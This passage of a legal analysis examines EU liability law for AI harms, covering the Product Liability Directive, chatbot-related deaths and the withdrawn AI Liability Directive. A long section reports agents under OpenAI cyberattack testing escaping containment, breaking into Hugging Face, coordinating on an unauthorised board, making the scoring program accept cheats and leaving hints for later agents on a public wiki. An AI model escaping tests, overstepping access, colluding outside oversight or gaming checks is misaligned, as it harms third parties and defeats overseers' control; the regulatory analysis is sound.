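
The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, includes software in its definition of a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

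Companies often update chatbots, so an old chatbot can come under the new rules. According to the Directive's recitals, a product that is substantially modified by a software update counts as put on the market or into service at the time of the modification. Suppose a laboratory launched a chatbot in 2024 and replaces its model in 2027. A claimant could rely on the Directive if the new model was a substantial modification, for example because it changed what the chatbot does and created a danger that the laboratory's original risk assessment had not foreseen. The laboratory might reply that the change was a routine improvement.

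If a 16-year-old in Belgium died in circumstances like those the Raines allege, after using a chatbot released in 2027, the provider could first argue that the harm came from information, which is not a product according to the Directive's recitals. In *KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice held under the 1985 directive that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed bad health advice. But a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, responds to its user, and the Directive's recitals make a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A court would probably treat the way the chatbot conducts a conversation as part of how the software works, much as Judge Conway did with design.

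Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the specific needs of its intended users. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. The intended purpose still partly affects the assessment, through the product's presentation and intended users, but a provider can't defeat the claim just by stating a narrow purpose.

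Terms of use would be an even weaker defence than in California. Article 15 bars manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability by contract, and a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. Under Article 13, a court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the harm. National courts would decide how to apply that rule to a teenager in crisis.

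Member states have until the same date, 9 December 2026, to write the Directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act of 1989. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company. They would have to rely on existing national law, interpreted as far as possible in line with the Directive, or claim against the state for the delay.

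#### How a claimant can prove a defect

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is hard if the evidence is in the provider's internal test results, so Article 9 allows a court to order disclosure once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

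- It presumes a defect if the provider fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
- It presumes either or both if proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

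The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

The rule on broken safety requirements may be of little use to the Belgian family, because few mandatory safety requirements apply to a general chatbot that is not high-risk. The gap in the AI Act therefore also makes compensation harder to obtain. If the same failure occurred in a high-risk system, a missing risk assessment under Article 9 of the AI Act could lead the court to presume a defect. It is also doubtful that the chatbot's failure counts as an "obvious malfunction", because the Directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

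The rule on excessive difficulty is more promising for the family. The recitals mention machine learning and cases in which a claimant would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. But the family would still have to show that the chatbot probably contributed to the death, and this is difficult only partly because the chatbot is technically complex. A suicide usually has several causes, and no test data can show what would have happened without the conversations.

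#### The model as a component

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models it runs on. If a small company instead built a companion app on a laboratory's model, the app company would be the manufacturer of the product and the laboratory would be the manufacturer of a component. Under Article 8, the laboratory would also be liable if a defect in the model made the app defective. The injured person could then claim the full amount from either company, which matters if the app company has no money.

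The laboratory has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or from the app company's instructions. That defence would be strong if the app company told the model to play a devoted partner and removed the crisis messages, but weak if the model encouraged self-harm in ordinary conversation whatever the app did. The documentation that model providers must give their customers could be important evidence of which weaknesses the laboratory disclosed.

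A court could also ask whether the bare model was defective, since a model has no intended purpose under the AI Act. The Directive avoids that difficulty by referring to foreseeable use. Companion apps are a well-known use of language models, so a laboratory that sells access to a model should expect them. Developers who supply free and open-source software outside a commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds that software into a commercial product is liable for the whole product.

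*Garcia* raised the same issue in the United States, because Megan Garcia claimed that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats this as one of the case's three main questions. Judge Conway let the claim continue, but the parties settled before it was decided.

#### Which damage counts

The Directive compensates only certain kinds of damage, and only people can claim, not companies. The injured person need not be the product's user.

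| Harm from an AI system | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to a death or a diagnosed depression | Yes | Death and personal injury count, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| A health chatbot calls a heart attack indigestion, and the delay damages the user's heart | Yes | Personal injury |
| An image tool undresses a woman in a photo | Only if she suffers medically recognised psychological harm | Humiliation and loss of privacy are not enough by themselves |
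| An assistant deletes someone's family photos | Yes | Destroyed data count unless their owner uses them professionally |
| A chatbot ranks a job applicant unfairly | No | Discrimination and purely financial loss are excluded |
| A chatbot recommends the wrong party to a voter | No | She has suffered none of the listed kinds of damage |

In covered cases, the claimant must still prove a defect and a causal link. Parents' compensation for grief depends on national law, so the same death could lead to very different awards in two member states.

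### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

The proposal would have left each country's rules on fault and damage in place but made it easier to prove that fault caused harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They would also have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused a system's output if the duty was meant to prevent the damage and the breach had probably influenced the output. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only where the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

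The rules would have covered any damage national law recognised, including discrimination, and allowed claims against deployers as well as providers. A woman whom the specialised CV tool had ranked low could have asked for the maker's test results. If the maker had never tested for bias, the court could have presumed that this failure led to her low score. EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, but applicants usually lack such facts and have no general right to see the employer's records.

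The proposal would have helped applicants much less if a manager had ranked them with a general chatbot. Its presumption depended on a breach of duty, and a laboratory that has properly excluded recruitment has no duty under Article 9 of the AI Act to test for bias. A claimant would have had to find a duty of care in national law.

### How much of the gap compensation can fill

Liability has a clear advantage over the AI Act for general chatbots because legislators don't have to list harmful uses in advance and providers can't escape responsibility through careful wording. If courts make providers pay for foreseeable injuries, providers have a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them, which they can probably do better than a regulator. AI Laws concludes from *Garcia* that existing doctrines are flexible enough to deal with harm from AI.

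The suits appear to have influenced companies already. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about helping people in distress, and it introduced parental controls a month later. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits were not the only reason.

But the incentive works only if injured people sue and have a fair chance of winning. Someone who gets slightly worse after bad medical advice may never connect the two, and even if they do, a lawyer may not take the case. Collective claims by consumer organisations could help with small injuries, but not with harms the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as unfair rankings and skewed voting advice. These are also among the harms the AI Act is least likely to prevent when they come from a general chatbot.

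Courts also set standards slowly. *Garcia* settled without a ruling on which safeguards a chatbot needs, and many other cases may settle too. American companies could face different standards in different states. Rinkerman (2026) notes the argument that piecemeal state liability might hold back AI development. That argument supports a common rule, but it doesn't justify leaving injured people without a remedy. A stronger objection is that a provider afraid of large awards might make its chatbot refuse every conversation about distress, including those that would have helped someone.

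Public authorities can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight American state attorneys general brought separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about safety. State consumer-protection laws generally allow courts to order changes as well as penalties. However, such suits depend heavily on what a company has said about its product, so a provider that promised less would be harder to sue.

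## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: harm with no user and no stated purpose

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, running them as agents with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, the agents gained internet access and entered other companies' systems, and the main driver was a research model that the company used only internally. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR and Redwood Research, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and Greenblatt reports that they worked together to make the test's scoring program accept cheats.

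No customer asked for this attack and OpenAI had not set it as a task, so the AI Act's provisions on markets, purposes and misuse are hard to apply.

### Was there a product on the market?

Most of a provider's duties under the Act start when it places a system or model on the EU market, or puts a system into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

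OpenAI would struggle to rely on Article 2(6), because it develops models to sell them and tests them partly to learn whether it can sell them safely. Recital 25 treats such product-oriented work separately from pure science, and the work fits Article 2(8) much better.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) may not cover every model in the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If so, OpenAI was not testing it before its release, so the exclusion should not apply to it. The exclusion more plausibly covers the unreleased research model, which was the main cause of the incident.

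The argument that the agents put themselves into service by escaping is weak on the wording of the Act. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use in the EU. OpenAI did not supply these agents to anyone. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews interview in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called the argument "a bit of a stretch".

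Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. The agents' accidental escape from a simulation does not fit that definition, even though it reached Hugging Face's real servers.

The Commission instead relies on the effects of the escape. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier went slightly further in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* He said the Act applies to providers "starting from the testing phase" if they lose control of a model and this affects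 the internal market.

This is a sensible policy, but Article 2(8) contains no rule that ends the exclusion when a test goes wrong. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but that definition determines what a provider must assess, not when its duties begin. The Commission needs another provision to support its reading, and the best candidate is in the rules on models.

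### Purpose and misuse in an internal test

An internal test has no customers, so most of the usual evidence of intended purpose, such as instructions and sales materials, is missing. A court might conclude from the test's documentation that the agents' purpose was to solve security exercises, but Annex III does not list that use. The agents were therefore not high-risk, whether they had that purpose or no intended purpose at all. The draft high-risk guidelines would not change this, because their rule on broad descriptions depends on how a provider presents its product.

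Misuse seems to fit better at first, because under Article 3(13) it can also result from "interaction with other systems". Agents that exchange messages and plan an attack together are an obvious example.

The definition still requires a "use", and the only users here were OpenAI's own testers. It is also unclear how many systems there were. If each agent was a separate AI system, the agents interacted with other AI systems. But under the Commission's draft rule on linked agents, a group with a combined purpose can count as one system, which would make messages between its parts internal. The number of systems may not matter, since the agents also interacted with Hugging Face's software.

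OpenAI had some reason to expect trouble. OpenAI's technical report records that agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. A break-in at another company went far beyond either incident, but after two warnings OpenAI could hardly call further coordination unforeseeable.

Even if the attack counted as foreseeable misuse, that would have little legal effect, because Article 9 covers only high-risk systems. OpenAI therefore had no duty under the purpose-based rules to contain its test.

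### Model duties before release

The obligations in Article 55 do not depend on a model's purpose, and they cover systemic risks from its development as well as from its sale and use. The Hugging Face incident closely fits loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess.

Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, which under recital 114 should take place especially before a model's first release. A laboratory can only find out how well a model attacks computers by letting it attack something, so the Act in effect calls for tests like OpenAI's. It would be odd for the Act to require a dangerous test without requiring the laboratory to contain it.

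In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission told Soares (2026) that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement, which matches the Commission's 2025 model guidelines. But the duties fall on a "provider", and under Article 3(3) a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. On one reading, the duties apply to the whole life of a model only if the company eventually places it on the market, because otherwise there may be no provider.

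Recital 97 is the main text on internal use. It says the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It then says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The next sentence excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

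These statements are consistent if the word "always" limits only the exception for internal processes. A company that uses a very capable model in its daily work would then have the duties, while one that is only studying the model would not. The Commission could reply that "always" must also cover research, because the danger is the same. But recitals cannot create duties, and the exclusion for research also appears in the binding definition of a general-purpose model.

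| Situation of the model | Do the Article 55 duties apply? |
|---|---|
| On sale in the EU, and tested again with fewer safeguards | Yes |
| Unreleased, but developed from the same pre-training run as a model on sale | Yes, if it counts as the same model, as the Commission's guidelines suggest |
| Unreleased, but essential to running the laboratory's public chatbot | Probably, because the guidelines treat this as placing on the market |
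| Unreleased, trained separately and used only for research | Disputed |

OpenAI's research model could fit any of the last three descriptions. The company calls it "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't show whether the two came from the same pre-training run. If they did, the Commission would have a much easier case, because it could treat the research model as a version of one already on the market. The Commission could also ask what OpenAI's staff used the research model for outside the tests.

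Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers extend before a model is released. He traces the problem to the Act's origin in product law, which starts from a product's release. That suits a factory-made press, which can hurt the public only after it leaves the factory, but a model with internet access can cause harm before anyone sells it.

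### Which incidents a provider must report

When a provider reports a serious incident to the AI Office under Article 55, it must include possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, also inform national authorities. Article 73's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems did not apply here. The Act does not require the victim to report the incident, although cybersecurity or data-protection law may.

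Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in at a technology company does not clearly belong on this list, though it might qualify if it seriously damaged the company's systems or if the agents obtained personal data in breach of data-protection law. The Code of Practice is clearer. It requires a first report on serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of the provider learning that its model was involved. OpenAI had publicly linked its models to the attack by 21 July, so its first report under the Code was due by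 26 July at the latest.

Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. A private briefing is useful to a regulator, but it may leave out information that a formal report should include.

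In another incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed in September that it had received no formal report. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

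The other incident involved DseWiki, a German website for software developers that anyone could edit. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four researchers attributed 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July to 3,103 agents, which used the site to store results and leave hints for later agents. OpenAI did report this case, but the Commission would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case does not fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breach and serious harm.

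Yet an incident of this kind may be the most useful one to report. Agents that leave messages for one another on a neglected website have done little damage, but they have shown that they can coordinate outside their test. At OpenAI, the less damaging event came in May and the more damaging one in July. A definition based on harm requires a report only after the more damaging event. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

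A wider definition could produce too many reports. Laboratories run so many tests that the AI Office could not read a report on every minor failure, such as an agent opening the wrong file. A rule could instead require a report whenever an agent under test reaches a system outside the test without permission, whether or not it causes damage. That would cover the RubyGems and DseWiki cases but not failures that stayed inside the laboratory.

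### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information under Article 91. That article lets it demand documents and any further information it needs to check whether a model provider complies with Articles 53 and 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

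These first requests were general. One set, sent to providers of the most advanced models, covered security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Another set, unrelated to escaped agents, went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

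Reports differ on when the Commission asked about the incidents themselves. Euronews linked requests to the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases on 14 October, and said the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent the incident-specific questions on Friday 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her statement, which is the most direct evidence of the date.

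In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe and which models were involved. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she believed that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This weakens a system that relies on providers' reports, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

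In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be better than claiming that an escaped agent was on the market, because Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development. Article 2(8) would still be an obstacle for any model that the companies had not released.

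The Commission's power to fine model providers began only on 2 August 2026, 20 days after the end of the period that OpenAI's investigation covered, so a fine based only on the July attack would be open to challenge. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission could show that a provider's risk management was still inadequate after 2 August, or that the provider failed to report something it was still obliged to report.

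If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers technical access to models, the choice of independent experts and a company's opportunity to respond to preliminary findings. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks that is far too few.

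### Do agents need new rules?

Much of the literature on agents concludes that the Act already covers them. The Act does not define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) shows that agents meet every element of its definition of an AI system. The definition refers to "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes both an agent that asks permission before every step and one that never asks. According to the paper, the lack of a definition for agents is deliberate, because the Act regulates systems whatever their technical design.

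In its 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve*, the AI policy non-profit The Future Society similarly concluded that agents can come under the model rules if they run on a model with systemic risk, and under the high-risk rules if their purpose includes a listed use. The report groups the necessary measures under risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls on deployment and human oversight. It argues that the model's provider should build the basic tools, and that the system's provider and the deployer should adapt and apply them.

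*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious about that division. It agrees that most agents are AI systems but stresses that they are not necessarily high-risk. It also argues that agents widen the gap between what different companies know. The company that builds an agent may not understand the model's tendencies, and the model's provider may not know which tools the agent can use. OpenAI did not have that problem in July because it controlled both the models and the tests.

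Suppose the warehouse company that screened applicants with a chatbot now buys a general agent to order supplies. While looking for a lower price, the agent guesses a password and enters a supplier's customer database. The agent is clearly an AI system on the market. But ordering supplies is not a listed use, so its provider has no duty under Article 9 to foresee the break-in, and the warehouse company has no duty under Article 26 to supervise the agent. The laboratory that built the model must assess systemic risks, but a break-in at one supplier is probably too small to count as one.

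The Act's definitions therefore do cover agents, but its duties apply to them less fully than the claim that it covers them suggests. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible if a model hacks a website after its provider has sold it. The new Product Liability Directive would not help the supplier either, because companies cannot claim under it.

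Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, want the law changed. They argue that it does not apply to research, testing or development and that the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive left people without adequate protection. The Commission rejects the claim about research, testing and development. Scannell thinks that legislators never envisaged agents escaping during tests, whereas Benifei says that the Act anticipated rogue agents and gives the AI Office strong powers over models on the market. This is compatible with his call for change, which concerns what happens before release and who pays for harm afterwards.

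Other groups, including The Future Society, would begin with enforcement. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they ask the EU to use its existing rules fully, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check providers' claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results, because the strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves. Better enforcement would help with models on sale, but it cannot settle whether a laboratory has duties for a model it has never released.

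An amendment could settle that by ending the exclusion in Article 2(8) once a test affects people or systems outside the test. This would put the Commission's present reading into the law, but authorities could act only after an escape. A stronger amendment would require laboratories to contain tests of dangerous capabilities from the start, whether or not they plan to sell the model. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its provider fixes a safety problem, and the same restriction could apply during tests.

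Laboratories might respond to a strict rule by running fewer of the tests that reveal these dangers. Legislators could reduce that risk by penalising companies for poor containment or for failing to report an escape promptly, rather than for the escape itself.
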